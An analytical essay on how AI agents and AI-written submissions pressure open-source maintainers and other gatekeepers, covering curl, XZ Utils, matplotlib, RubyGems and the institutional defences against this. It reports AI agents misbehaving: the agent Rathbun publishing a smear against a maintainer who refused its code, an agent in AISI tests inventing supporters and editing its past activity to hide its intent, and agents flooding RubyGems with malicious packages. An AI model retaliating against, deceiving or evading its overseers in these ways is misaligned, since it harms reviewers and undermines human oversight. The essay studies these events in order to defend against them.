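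The program curl, which transfers data, runs on perhaps 30 billion devices and services. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained for months about worthless AI-written security reports, and early in 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. In April he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), on his blog daniel.haxx.se, that slop was no longer a problem. About 15% or 16% of reports now described a real vulnerability. When he asked other projects whether they saw the same trend, people from 27 of them, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they did.

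But the number of reports kept rising. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by May curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. On one public holiday that month, 18 arrived within 24 hours. He told curl's mailing list in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* that this would have been two months' worth two years earlier.

Reports to curl have become more accurate, but their number has grown so much that the team rejects more of them than before. At one report a day, with 16% confirmed, the team has to tell about 300 reporters a year that they haven't found a vulnerability. At half that rate, with 5% confirmed, it would have been about 170. More rejections mean more potential quarrels, because reporters have little reason to retaliate against a maintainer who agrees with them. Genuine reports also take longer to deal with, because somebody has to write a fix, work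 out when the flaw appeared and explain it to users.

### How often a refusal leads to a protest

Raskin and colleagues also measured how often people object when a maintainer turns down AI-generated work, which was previously a guess. The people who submitted the pull requests protested in 4.1% of cases, or about 73 times. At July's volume, that is about 14 protests a month across all 10,000 projects.

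Most of these were probably nothing like the attack on Shambaugh. The category includes people who questioned the decision, denied using AI or asked the maintainer to reopen the request, as well as those who lashed out, and the study doesn't count the last group separately. Many of the requests presumably came from people who had used an AI tool, not from agents acting alone. But Raskin and colleagues only read the discussion under each pull request, so they would have missed an accusation like Rathbun's, which was on a separate website, unless somebody had linked to it.

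The people who refused requests were easy to identify because GitHub normally shows which account labelled or closed each one. Maintainers labelled 97.5% of the requests themselves and closed 90%, while automated tools closed only 6%.

Many of these maintainers would also have had trouble defending their decision afterwards. In 117 cases the maintainer's only stated reason was that the request looked AI-generated, and in 439 the maintainer gave no reason. Raskin and colleagues suggest that some had grown too tired to explain. Giving no reason saves time and leaves an accuser nothing to quote, but it also leaves the accuser free to supply a motive, and the maintainer has no earlier explanation to point to.

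### Projects with one or two maintainers

An attack that drives one person away from a project does limited damage if twenty people share the work, but many projects have far fewer. In a survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers to look after their software, 44% of maintainers said they worked alone and another 20% said they had one colleague.

Those figures describe the maintainers who answered, whose projects may be small and unimportant. The evidence on widely used software is weaker. BriefGlance's *Open Source at a Crossroads* (2026), which relays a press release, reports on npm, the main library of JavaScript code. It says that nearly half of the npm packages with over a million monthly downloads have only one maintainer each. Downloads overstate how many people depend on a package, because computers fetch the same package each time somebody rebuilds a program. Still, if the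 figure is roughly right, thousands of programs depend on people with no obvious replacement.

Recruiting hasn't kept up either. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) describes a growing gap between the number of people who take part in projects and the number who feel responsible for them.

Even when a team shares a gatekeeping role, the public may blame one person. Stenberg (2026) lists seven members of curl's security team, but writes that much of the world still treats curl as his project, or even equates it with him. He adds that he can't help taking criticism of it personally. Whichever of the seven made a decision, a smear about it would probably name Stenberg.

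### How strangers pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files, included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In March 2024 the developer Andres Freund discovered that Collin's co-maintainer, known as Jia Tan, had hidden code in it that would have let an attacker run commands on other people's computers. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) traces how Tan became co-maintainer.

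Tan sent the project a harmless first contribution in October 2021, then other useful ones. In April 2022 somebody using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's public mailing list that Collin was too slow to accept contributions. In May a poster named Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for the delay and wrote that his resources were "too limited", that something had to change, and that Tan might have a bigger role in future.

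In June Kumar wrote that the "current maintainer lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore". Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues had limited his ability to care, and that the work was unpaid. Thirteen days later Ens wrote that he was sorry about Collin's mental health and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. By the end of June Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already", and by the end of the year Tan could change the code directly.

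Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* includes just eight messages from Kumar and Ens, most of them a few lines long. None contained a threat, but Kumar accused Collin of not caring. Collin defended himself by revealing something private, which Ens then used to argue for replacing him.

Cox thinks the complainers were probably fake identities meant to get Tan more control. Many of their email addresses had never appeared elsewhere on the internet. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that this view is widespread, but nobody has proved it. Securelist also raised the possibility that Kumar and Ens were unconnected with Tan and happened to complain at the right time. LWN adds that harsh criticism of slow maintainers is "not uncommon", so Collin had little reason to be suspicious.

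The pressure may have mattered less than it seems in hindsight. Collin had already said in May, before the harshest messages, that he needed help and that Tan might provide it. As an overworked volunteer with one reliable helper, he might well have promoted Tan anyway, perhaps a few months later.

Similar accounts appeared in March 2024, this time pressing the volunteers who run Debian, a version of Linux, to adopt the sabotaged release. When one volunteer objected to their methods, an account asked whether they could skip the "policy debate" and just fix the problem. Debian adopted the release on 27 March, and Freund reported the sabotage the next day.

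This case poses a problem for the local-harm view, which depends on institutions replacing or supporting people who are struggling. Collin found a capable colleague to share the work, but that colleague was the attacker. For nearly two years, anyone who checked would have concluded that the project had recovered.

The campaign took more than two years, which limits how many projects a human team could target this way. AI agents could write useful patches for hundreds of projects at once and maintain fake impatient users for each. The agent in AISI's tests invented its supporters within days. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity, according to AISI. The agent failed, but unlike Tan, it was asking a stranger to trust it immediately.

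### Whether overwork or fear drives maintainers out

Surveys from before AI agents suggest that maintainers leave mainly because of overwork and competing demands. Tidelift surveyed hundreds of maintainers in late 2022, according to Grams in *Maintainer burnout is real*. Sonar, which republished the results, reports that 22% had quit a project and another 36% had considered doing so. The table gives the main reasons; respondents could choose more than one.

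| Reason for quitting or considering it | Share citing it |
|---|---|
| Other things in life and work took priority | 54% |
| Lost interest | 51% |
| Burnout | 44% |
| Not paid enough to make it worthwhile | 38% |
| Took too much time | 36% |

Harassment is not among the reasons Sonar lists. The closest is being overwhelmed by users' demands. In Tidelift's previous survey, 60% cited other priorities and 50% cited burnout. The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* draws the same conclusion about competing commitments from two surveys.

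The answers mix people who quit with people who only considered it, and the two groups may have had different reasons. They also date from before maintainers had any reason to fear an AI agent. Newer discussions often repeat the same figures. *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes*, a commentary on Miranda Heath's burnout report, gives 60% for quitting or considering it and 44% for burnout. These look like Tidelift's numbers, so they probably aren't independent confirmation.

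The evidence from 2026 shows strain but includes no count of departures. Maintainers of Godot, a program for making video games, reported exhaustion and lost morale from AI-generated submissions, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout* (2026). Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who wrote that several groups within the Python community were taking the year off because of burnout.

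Stenberg, who has described his situation in the most detail, normally works 50 hours a week on curl. By May 2026 he was working more than ever, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried. He wrote that the pressure was mainly mental, because the team could in principle ignore security reports but felt responsible for software it had helped put on so many devices. In July the team stopped accepting them and planned to resume on 3 August, according to Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026).

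This is a fear of leaving a dangerous flaw in place, and it makes people work harder. AI-written reports can exploit it without attacking anyone. One reader of Stenberg's post, who had helped with the Linux kernel's rules on such reports, complained that the reports list catastrophic consequences so convincingly that it is very hard to put them aside until later.

By a rough calculation, AI security reports could take up far more of a maintainer's time than answering smears. Another of Stenberg's readers estimated that each report adds 30 to 90 minutes of work. At one report a day, that is about 180 to 550 hours a year. If answering a smear takes five hours, a maintainer would have to face about 37 to 110 smears a year to lose as much time. Smears may cause far more distress per hour, but no maintainer is known to have faced more than one from AI agents.

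Overwork is therefore very likely the main reason maintainers leave at present, and it also makes attacks more likely to succeed. Heath's report, as summarised by the Open Source Pledge, links burnout to high demands, low reward and a feeling of unfairness. According to Lippert's *Many open source maintainers quit*, about 60% of maintainers earn nothing from the work, so a public insult from a machine could easily make them feel more unfairly treated. Collin's case suggests that exhausted maintainers may also accept help without checking carefully who is offering it.

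There is little sign so far that tired or frightened maintainers have become lenient. The acceptance rate for pull requests fell in 2025. Widespread leniency should have raised it, unless the quality of the requests fell enough to offset the effect. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests in the study by Raskin and colleagues, but this is weak evidence because a maintainer who approved bad code to avoid a row is unlikely to have labelled it as slop first.

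The same data could help show whether maintainers change their behavior out of fear or fatigue. A researcher could compare maintainers who had each closed several of these requests and received an angry protest with those who had closed several and received none. Both groups would have had similar workloads, so if the first group then reviewed less or approved more, the protests would be the likelier explanation. With only about 73 protests, many of them polite, the study could detect a large effect but would probably miss a small one.

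### Prominent officials and obscure volunteers

Prominent people seem likely to be the most exposed. More people want something from a senior regulator than from the maintainer of a charting library, and the regulator's decisions are worth more to them. Data on human attackers fit this expectation, since election officials in large jurisdictions report far more harassment than those in small ones.

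Prominent people usually lose less from each attack. One anonymous blog post will not dominate the search results for a regulator with a press office and hundreds of existing news stories. Suppose a regulator has a 30% chance of a smear this year that would do 50 units of harm, and a volunteer has a 2% chance of one that would do 500. The regulator's expected loss is 15 and the volunteer's is 10. The volunteer may still be the one who leaves. If the unpaid role brings only 8 units of satisfaction, it is no longer worth an expected loss of 10, while the regulator's salary and career easily outweigh a loss of 15.

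Which gatekeepers an AI agent attacks depends largely on whether someone ordered the attack. An operator who wants a particular ruling will target whoever can make it, so prominent people are more exposed to ordered attacks. If an agent retaliates on its own, it will go after the person who refused it, who at the moment is much more likely to be a volunteer code reviewer.

AI also raises the risk more for obscure people than for famous ones, who always had enemies willing to put effort into attacking them. Obscurity used to protect volunteers reasonably well, but it stops doing so once an attack takes little effort.

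Attacks on obscure people probably deter fewer others, though, because fewer people hear about them. An attack on a famous regulator will reach a far larger audience, but a volunteer who reads about it may reasonably think that a regulator's situation is very different from their own. Shambaugh's case was unusual because he was an ordinary target and the attack on him drew a huge audience, so thousands of people in similar roles could imagine themselves in his place.

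The most exposed gatekeepers are probably those whose work is important enough to attract an attacker but who have no institution behind them. Stenberg notes that curl is not owned by a company or part of a larger organisation. Collin was even more exposed. In 2022 he was maintaining his software more or less alone as it spread to computers around the world, and hardly anyone outside his field had heard of him.

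## How institutions protect the role when a person is attacked

XZ Utils depended on one tired volunteer, but most gatekeeping institutions have more people, written rules and some money. On the local-harm view, these resources keep the gatekeeping going when an AI agent attacks one of the gatekeepers. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, so anyone testing it has to piece it together from claims about other problems.

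### The premises of the local-harm view

The argument starts from the claim that attacks fall on few people. This fits the record so far quite well. Rathbun attacked one maintainer, and Raskin and colleagues found that only about 4% of refusals of AI-generated code led to any protest at all. The claim has no obvious defender as a forecast. Shambaugh expects the opposite, and wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready".

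The next premise is that decisions belong to institutions, but individuals still have to make them. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* warns on behalf of the whole project that "we will flag and reject low-value contributions that we believe are AI generated". To apply that rule, a maintainer has to look at a contribution and decide what they believe about it, and a frightened maintainer can convince themselves that it is fine.

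The view also assumes that someone competent will fill each vacancy. Turnover figures for election officials support that assumption for paid posts, but XZ Utils is a reason to doubt it for unpaid ones.

Simon, Altay and Mercier come closest to the view that audiences learn to ignore smears, but they were writing about misinformation in public life and thought most people would never see that misinformation. The view seems true of colleagues and employers who hire often, but doubtful for someone who looks up a name once.

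The last premise is that defence gets cheaper along with attack, which companies that sell AI tools have the most reason to believe.

In the formula for lost gatekeepers, rare attacks mean a low A, and sceptical audiences mean a low p, because onlookers have less to fear from a post that nobody believes. Institutional decisions and filled vacancies both raise r, the share of the loss that institutions recover. If r is close to 1, the other premises hardly matter, which helps the local-harm view because two of them are hard to reconcile. Audiences will learn from experience to doubt smears only if they see many of them, and they won't see many if attacks stay rare.

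### Whether defence gets cheaper

GitHub has given reasons both to accept and to doubt that defence gets easier. Its *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that creating a pull request has never been easier, while reviewing one still takes a human about as long as before. But the company also sells an AI reviewer. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), the cheapest version had a median cost of $0.19 per review and caught an estimated 57% of the issues in GitHub's own tests. The most thorough version cost $7.90 and caught 67%.

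At those prices, reviewing all 342 of the "slop" requests that Raskin and colleagues counted in May 2026 would have cost between $65 and about $2,700, spread over 10,000 projects, so money is clearly not the obstacle. But an AI reviewer looks for bugs, and matplotlib rejected Rathbun's code because of who had sent it. If an AI reviewer had found no bugs, the refusal would only have been harder to defend.

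People also have to check what automated tools find. Help Net Security reports that when the security company Forescout studied networking software, automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation took about 80 more. The researchers reviewed 312 possible vulnerabilities and confirmed 99.

Something similar happened to curl in November. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) describes enrolling the project in a service that Anthropic runs to find security flaws in important open-source software. The first email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, all but one rated low in severity, and 23 ordinary bugs. At the 30 to 90 minutes per report that one of Stenberg's readers had estimated, the 45 vulnerabilities would take between 22 and 68 hours. But curl had asked for the scan, and many of the findings came with a suggested patch. Stenberg thought outsiders would probably have found the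 same problems and reported them separately.

Defence is getting easier where a machine can do the whole task, such as spotting a bug or blocking a flood of new accounts. But gatekeepers still have to refuse strangers and live with their reactions, which is the part of the job that made Shambaugh a target and is not getting much easier.

### Group decisions and anonymity

An institution can make its people harder to single out by refusing requests in its own name. The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches researchers to program, bars contributions from AI agents and gives its maintainers a standard reply for anything that seems to break its AI policy. A maintainer who pastes in that reply is clearly applying a policy, and an agent would have trouble using it as evidence that the maintainer is insecure.

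The reply protects the maintainer's motives better than their identity, because GitHub still shows which account posted it. It can also be unfair to honest contributors, since someone who wrote every line by hand may get a form letter suggesting that they didn't, and may have trouble finding out who made the mistake. A project with one maintainer gains nothing from it, because everybody knows who "we" refers to.

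Many journals already give their reviewers anonymity, which goes further and is probably the best protection against a smear. But it also protects bad reviewers. In the psychiatry trial, signed reviews were better and more courteous than unsigned ones. Maintainers could also use pseudonyms, but many volunteers get little from the work except credit, and a pseudonym makes it harder to show that work to an employer. It is also awkward for a project to demand real names from contributors while its own reviewers hide theirs.

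### Lawyers and money

Outside help can reduce the harm an attack does to its target. The Election Official Legal Defense Network, for example, connects harassed American election officials with lawyers who work for free. A target with such a lawyer can demand a correction or answer a threat without spending their savings. Someone has to organise and pay for this help, which is easier for a recognised profession than for people who maintain software in their spare time.

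Curl is a discouraging example of how hard it is to raise the money. When the project stopped taking vulnerability reports in July, the team kept supporting its paying customers. Stenberg thought worried companies might therefore buy support contracts, but according to his *What the bliss taught us* (2026), none did. He concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may have been right, but an institution will find it hard to pay for its gatekeepers' protection in advance if its users notice them only when something breaks.

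### Rules that admit only accountable humans

Matplotlib has kept its rule against agents since the attack on Shambaugh. By June 2026 its guide barred AI agents from opening issues (bug reports or requests for changes), sending pull requests or commenting. Humans may use AI to understand the code or get ideas, but they must say so in the pull request, and they may not tackle problems they couldn't solve without it. The project may ban people who harm it through irresponsible use of AI, or report them to GitHub.

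NumPy is a widely used Python library for numerical work, and its *AI Policy* requires a human to check and submit any generated code. A small project called Amsterdam went further and admitted only "identifiable human participants". The change is titled *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans* ("CoC" means code of conduct).

Amsterdam is a minor project, but its new rule is one of the few pieces of direct evidence about how onlookers react. When its developers heard that an agent had attacked a maintainer who refused it, they responded by refusing agents in writing, which is the opposite of what the deterrence argument predicts. But a project that became more lenient wouldn't have announced it, so public rule changes will tend to show only the defiant reactions.

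A rule against agents works only if maintainers can recognise them. According to LWN, Stenberg added a form to curl's security reports that asked whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. He also tried bans, but a banned user could open a new account the next day.

The rules will get harder to apply as more people work with agents. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September. Most of these needn't break any rule, since NumPy, for example, accepts generated code that a human has checked. But when so many requests start with an agent, maintainers can tell little from the look of the code about whether a person takes responsibility for it. Those who guess will sometimes accuse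 a human of being a machine, and that person may have a fair complaint.

Stenberg had some success with publicly ridiculing people who submitted bad reports, but not enough to stop the reports. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) describes his long conversation with one of them, who said that their professional life had been "ruined". Stenberg came away thinking that such people were often just misled and might learn from the experience, but he continued to defend the practice. Such ridicule isn't a smear if the report really was worthless, but the target may suffer in much the same way. Shame also works only on people with a reputation to lose, so this defence will mostly punish careless humans and won't deter agents with disposable accounts.

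### Vouching for newcomers

A project can also place fewer restrictions on trusted contributors than on everyone else. GitHub lets maintainers keep a list of contributors who are exempt from limits on pull requests, and it plans to grant some exemptions automatically. It is considering signals such as account age, organisation membership and a previous contribution that the project accepted.

These would stop an impulsive operator who started an agent yesterday, but they would not have stopped Jia Tan, who sent XZ Utils useful patches for months before gaining control. Agents don't get bored, so someone who planned ahead could register a thousand accounts today, have agents make small honest contributions with them, and use the accounts in a year.

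Vouching also creates a new decision for someone to resent. An agent left off the list can look up who decides, compare itself with the people who got on, and accuse the decision-maker of favouritism. Rathbun made a similar argument when it compared its own 36% speed-up with Shambaugh's 25%. Human newcomers who don't know anybody on the project would be at the same disadvantage and would have more cause to complain.

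### Limiting and closing submissions

GitHub gave projects several new controls in 2026. In February, GitHub (2026) let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who have permission to change the code. In June, GitHub (2026) added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) reports that projects could also limit who creates issues from the end of that month. In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced that an organisation could apply the cap to all its projects at once.

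Each control stops a different kind of trouble, and only the strictest would have stopped the request that led to the attack on Shambaugh.

| Control | Would it have stopped Rathbun's request to matplotlib? | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests from collaborators only | Yes | Everyone who wants to make a first contribution |
| Cap on open requests per outsider | No, because one request was enough | Outsiders with several good changes to offer |
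| Issues from collaborators only | No | Users who find a bug |

The cap also applies per project, so an agent could send one request to each of a thousand projects without reaching it. GitHub says it is looking at ways to catch this. An AI agent's requests already count towards its user's limit, so an operator can't get around the cap by running several agents on one account.

When a project setting blocks requests automatically, no maintainer's name appears on the decision. This is an advantage over closing requests by hand, although an AI agent could still find out who runs the project and blame them for the setting.

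The strict setting would have been a bad choice for matplotlib because the project had reserved the task for beginners, who aren't collaborators. According to Visual Studio Magazine, one developer called the February change "anti-OSS" (hostile to open-source software) and said it would "gatekeep new members". Others replied that maintainers had always been free to decide whether to accept outside contributions. The magazine found surprisingly little opposition to the later restriction on issues, even though a newcomer's first useful contribution is often a bug report.

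Curl has changed its rules more often than most projects. After ending its rewards for security reports, it moved the reports from the HackerOne service to GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the rewards. It then stopped accepting reports for all of July.

The maintainers felt relieved within days. They reviewed features they had been neglecting, and some travelled. Curl belongs to the CVE scheme, which numbers publicly known vulnerabilities and requires a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours. The team ignored that requirement for a month, and no emergency arose. Stenberg didn't know at the end of the month whether attackers had found and used any flaws during it, but he thought it unlikely.

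The flood of saved-up reports that the team had feared didn't come either. In his weekly report of 8 August 2026, Stenberg counted seven in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability. This supports the local-harm view, since an exhausted institution stopped one of its main jobs for a month and seems to have lost very little.

The relief had ended by 20 October, when Stenberg, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), described all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded and announced another change. From 26 October, people who find a flaw of low or medium severity have to report it publicly on GitHub, and only reports of serious flaws stay private. In recent years, more than 90% of reports were less than serious. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help to assess these, write the public notices about them and check that each fix is right.

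He accepts that the change hurts some users, because criminals will learn about minor flaws slightly before a fix is available. He doesn't mention a drawback for maintainers, who now have to turn down most unfounded reports in public while the argument is still going on. The difference shouldn't be too large, because curl already published reports once it had dealt with them, but a public dispute in progress gives an agent more to react to and an audience to appeal to.

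Curl can't stop taking vulnerability reports for good. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg explains that AI-assisted reports are now typically accurate, that ignoring them would leave users exposed, and that some of the maintainers sell support contracts that oblige them to provide secure releases. The project can't dismiss all minor flaws either, because the CVE scheme has an appeals process and someone else would then issue the CVE number. An appeals process limits the damage a frightened or unfair gatekeeper can do, and it gives people whose reports are rejected a better option than writing a hit piece. Most software projects have no similar process for rejected code.

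### When RubyGems closed to new users

RubyGems, the Ruby package site, shows who can get hurt when an institution defends itself against agents. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that the site received more than 2,000 junk packages on 11 and 12 May 2026. Researchers later attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents, but Gridinsoft's *RubyGems May Attack* notes that RubyGems can't confirm this from its own evidence.

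On 12 May, RubyGems staff suspended new account registration. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported that the staff planned to keep it closed until they had set up a firewall and tightened the limit on how fast people could create accounts. They also removed more than 500 malicious packages and blocked the accounts responsible. Registration reopened on 16 May.

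Throughout those four days, people who already had accounts could install and publish packages as usual. The closure harmed only people who didn't have one yet. A student who wanted to publish a first package that week had done nothing wrong but couldn't prove it, because the registration page had no way to distinguish students from agents.

The staff seem to have chosen well, since closing registration for four days is a small inconvenience compared with leaving the service unsafe. But the defence wasn't complete, as the researchers found another five packages from the same source at the end of May and 83 in June. If a similar wave came every month and each closed registration for four days, newcomers would be shut out for 48 days a year, or 13% of the time, though existing users might barely notice.

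### Removing the attack

These rules don't remove a smear that an agent has already published, because it is usually on a site that the target's institution doesn't control. The site's host can remove it, which would help the target more directly than any change to how a project accepts code.

RubyGems could remove junk packages quickly because they were on its own service and obviously junk. A host that receives a complaint about a blog post has to judge whether the accusation is true, usually without knowing either party. If it removes posts whenever somebody complains, guilty people will complain too. In the earlier example of 2,080 accusations, a host that removed them all would help 1,960 innocent reviewers but also remove 120 accurate complaints. An agent can also republish a removed post elsewhere within minutes, although the new copy would need new links before many people found it.

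### Going to court

A target who can't get a post removed may consider suing for defamation. In the United States, a private person generally has to show that someone published a false statement of fact about them, was at least careless about whether it was true, and caused them harm. Nearly all of this is harder to show when an AI agent wrote the smear.

The target may not know whom to sue. American courts let people sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then ask for an order that makes a website or internet provider identify the person. But courts also protect anonymous speech. In Doe v. Cahill, a 2005 case about a blogger who had insulted a town councillor, Delaware's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must produce enough evidence to support the claim before the critic is identified. That rule protects critics of the powerful, and it would also protect an AI's anonymous operator early in a case.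 Even if a court granted the order, it might reveal nothing useful if the operator had signed up with a false name and a throwaway email address.

Much of what hurts in a smear may also be legal. The claim that Shambaugh acted out of insecurity looks more like an opinion about his motives than a statement a court could find false. American law generally protects opinions, especially when the writer states the facts behind them. The invented details in the post would be easier to challenge in court, but they probably did less harm.

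A court would also have to consider whether the operator was at fault. Rathbun's operator claims not to have ordered the post or read it before it appeared. The court might decide that it is careless to tell an agent to blog often and then not read the blog, or that the operator had no reason to expect an attack on anyone. Suing the host instead is rarely an option, because Section 230, a 1996 law, generally shields websites from liability for what their users post.

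The best-known lawsuits over AI-generated falsehoods have targeted chatbot makers, and they offer limited guidance. In Walters v. OpenAI, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025, so no court decided whether Meta was liable.

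Someone smeared on a blog has a stronger legal claim than Walters did in two respects: the smear comes without a warning about errors, and its readers may well believe it. But the target still needs somebody to sue. The two Georgia election workers who won $148 million from Rudy Giuliani knew who had accused them. Even when the target knows, a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and every report of it repeats the accusation. For most reviewers, suing will be worth the trouble only if they have lost a job or something comparable.

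### Identifying agents and their operators

Shambaugh has proposed rules that would make such cases easier to handle. They would require AI agents to be identified as AI, make operators liable for what their agents do, let people trace an agent to its owner, and oblige platforms to enforce all this. Readers could discount an accusation if a label told them a machine had written it. Traceability would help the people targeted, and liability is meant to change how operators behave before anything goes wrong.

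Liability does little to deter operators whom targets can't trace. Suppose an operator's agent receives 100 refusals a year, one refusal in 10,000 leads to a smear, and a court would award $50,000 for it. The chance of a smear that year is about 1%, so the expected bill is $500 if every target can find the operator. That might persuade the operator to read posts before the agent publishes them. If only one target in 100 can find the operator, the expected bill falls to $5, and the operator has no financial reason to check the posts.

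An operator can switch an agent off at any time, and can stop it from publishing anything without approval. Rathbun's operator did neither for days after learning that people were upset. A comment from Rathbun's account argued, unconvincingly, that operators shouldn't be held responsible because a boss can discipline or dismiss a human subordinate, whereas an operator can do little except add a note to the agent's instructions.

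A rule requiring AI agents to be labelled and registered would be hard to enforce, because operators can run open models on their own computers, where no company checks for a label. The operators most likely to misuse an agent are also the least likely to register it. A rule strict enough to catch them might require everyone who posts online to prove who they are, which would expose junior researchers who complain about senior ones and gatekeepers who use pseudonyms to avoid attacks. A narrower rule could require hosts to keep a verified contact only for automated accounts and release it under a court order. It would miss agents that pose as humans, but it would have covered Rathbun, which openly presented itself as an AI.

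### Who pays for the defences

So far, the institutions that have published their rules have mostly become stricter. This counts against one prediction of the deterrence argument, that institutions will become more lenient as their people become frightened. Stenberg wrote that he aimed to decline more reports than before, on the grounds that many of the flaws would never harm a real user.

But most of these changes, including those at GitHub, curl and RubyGems, were meant to cope with too many submissions. Only matplotlib's and Amsterdam's rules have much to do with agents that attack people. A cap on pull requests doesn't show that an institution can protect someone from a smear. Maintainers who now receive fewer requests would have no more support than before if an agent wrote a post attacking one of them.

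Defences that reduce contact with hostile agents also reduce contact with strangers in general, and institutions recruit from strangers. Suppose a project has ten maintainers, two of whom leave each year, and attracts 100 newcomers a year, 2% of whom become maintainers three years later. The team stays at ten. If a new restriction halves the number of newcomers, the team stays at ten for another three years, then loses one maintainer a year. Eight years after the restriction, it is down to five.

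Anyone who checked in the second year would find a full team, fewer bad submissions and happier maintainers, and could reasonably conclude that the institution had adapted. Nobody in this example was afraid, so the loss doesn't confirm the deterrence argument as it stands. But it means that r, the share of the loss that institutions recover, can look high in the short run because the institution is using up people it will need later. The actual effect on newcomers could be much smaller than half, and GitHub's exemptions for trusted contributors may reduce it further. A researcher could measure it by comparing how many first-time contributors return in projects that adopted the February setting and in similar projects that didn't.

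A large company that writes its own software can turn strangers away because it hires its reviewers. A project that depends on volunteers can do this only for short periods. A project with a single maintainer can't share decisions or rotate the role, and if it closes to outsiders, it also shuts out anyone who might have become a second maintainer.

Some public bodies can't stop accepting submissions from outsiders. A university's misconduct office has to accept complaints from strangers, since they may be the only ones who know what happened, and an election office can't stop receiving ballots for a month. These bodies are usually better than software projects at coordinating their public statements and paying for lawyers, but AI agents can always reach them, including in large numbers.

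## Whether weaker gatekeeping would reduce oversight of AI agents or disturb social order

According to the deterrence argument, frightened gatekeepers would leave AI agents with less oversight. That can happen only where someone already checks the agents' work. Researchers have measured such checking best for software, because the sites that store code also record who approved each change.

### Who checks what agents write

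People still make nearly all of the final decisions to merge pull requests. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found only 54 merged pull requests, or 0.24% of the total, with an automated account recorded as the approver. In 33 of those, a human had reviewed the change before the automated account merged it.

One person's approval often decides whether a project accepts an AI agent's code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared requests to merge code from agents and humans in five software projects, which merged 41% of the agents' requests and 80% of the humans'. When someone other than the author had approved a request, the projects merged 95% of the agents' requests and 96% of the humans'. Without that approval, they merged only 12% of the agents' requests. Nearly all of these requests came from one agent, Devin, so other agents may fare differently. But if the pattern is typical, a single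 lenient reviewer can let bad code through.

Many code changes have no independent reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined who had looked at merged pull requests on GitHub. The table shows the average across projects.

| Who looked at the merged request | Requests from agents | Requests from humans |
|---|---|---|
| No human reviewer | 34.5% | 30.5% |
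| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

About a quarter of the agents' requests had a reviewer other than the person who ran the agent, compared with nearly half of the humans' requests. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) similarly found that the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of merged requests from agents, compared with 57.6% of those from humans.

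Agarwal and colleagues warn that the comparison depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. If the agent is treated as the author, the person who ran it counts as one, and agents' work gets more independent checking than humans' work does. The stricter definition, which excludes that person, seems better for judging deterrence, because someone who runs an agent usually wants its code merged and would approve it without being threatened. Attacks can weaken only the checks that other people make, and about three-quarters of these requests had none. However, the table leaves out requests that projects refused, which are the ones most likely to provoke an attack.

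Some figures understate human supervision of agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from agents, and visible human participation in only 16%. But a maintainer who reads a change and merges it without comment leaves no record of the review. In projects that received work from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans', so a lot of human-written code also gets merged without a recorded check.

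*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of AI policies among 1,000 of GitHub's most popular projects. Of the 118 policies, 74% required human involvement. In the paper's own survey of 239 practitioners, reviewers generally didn't reject code just because an AI had written it. They wanted a limited change with a clear purpose, evidence that it worked, and a person who would take responsibility for it afterwards.

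### Leniency that has nothing to do with fear

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. By then the number of requests had roughly tripled but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

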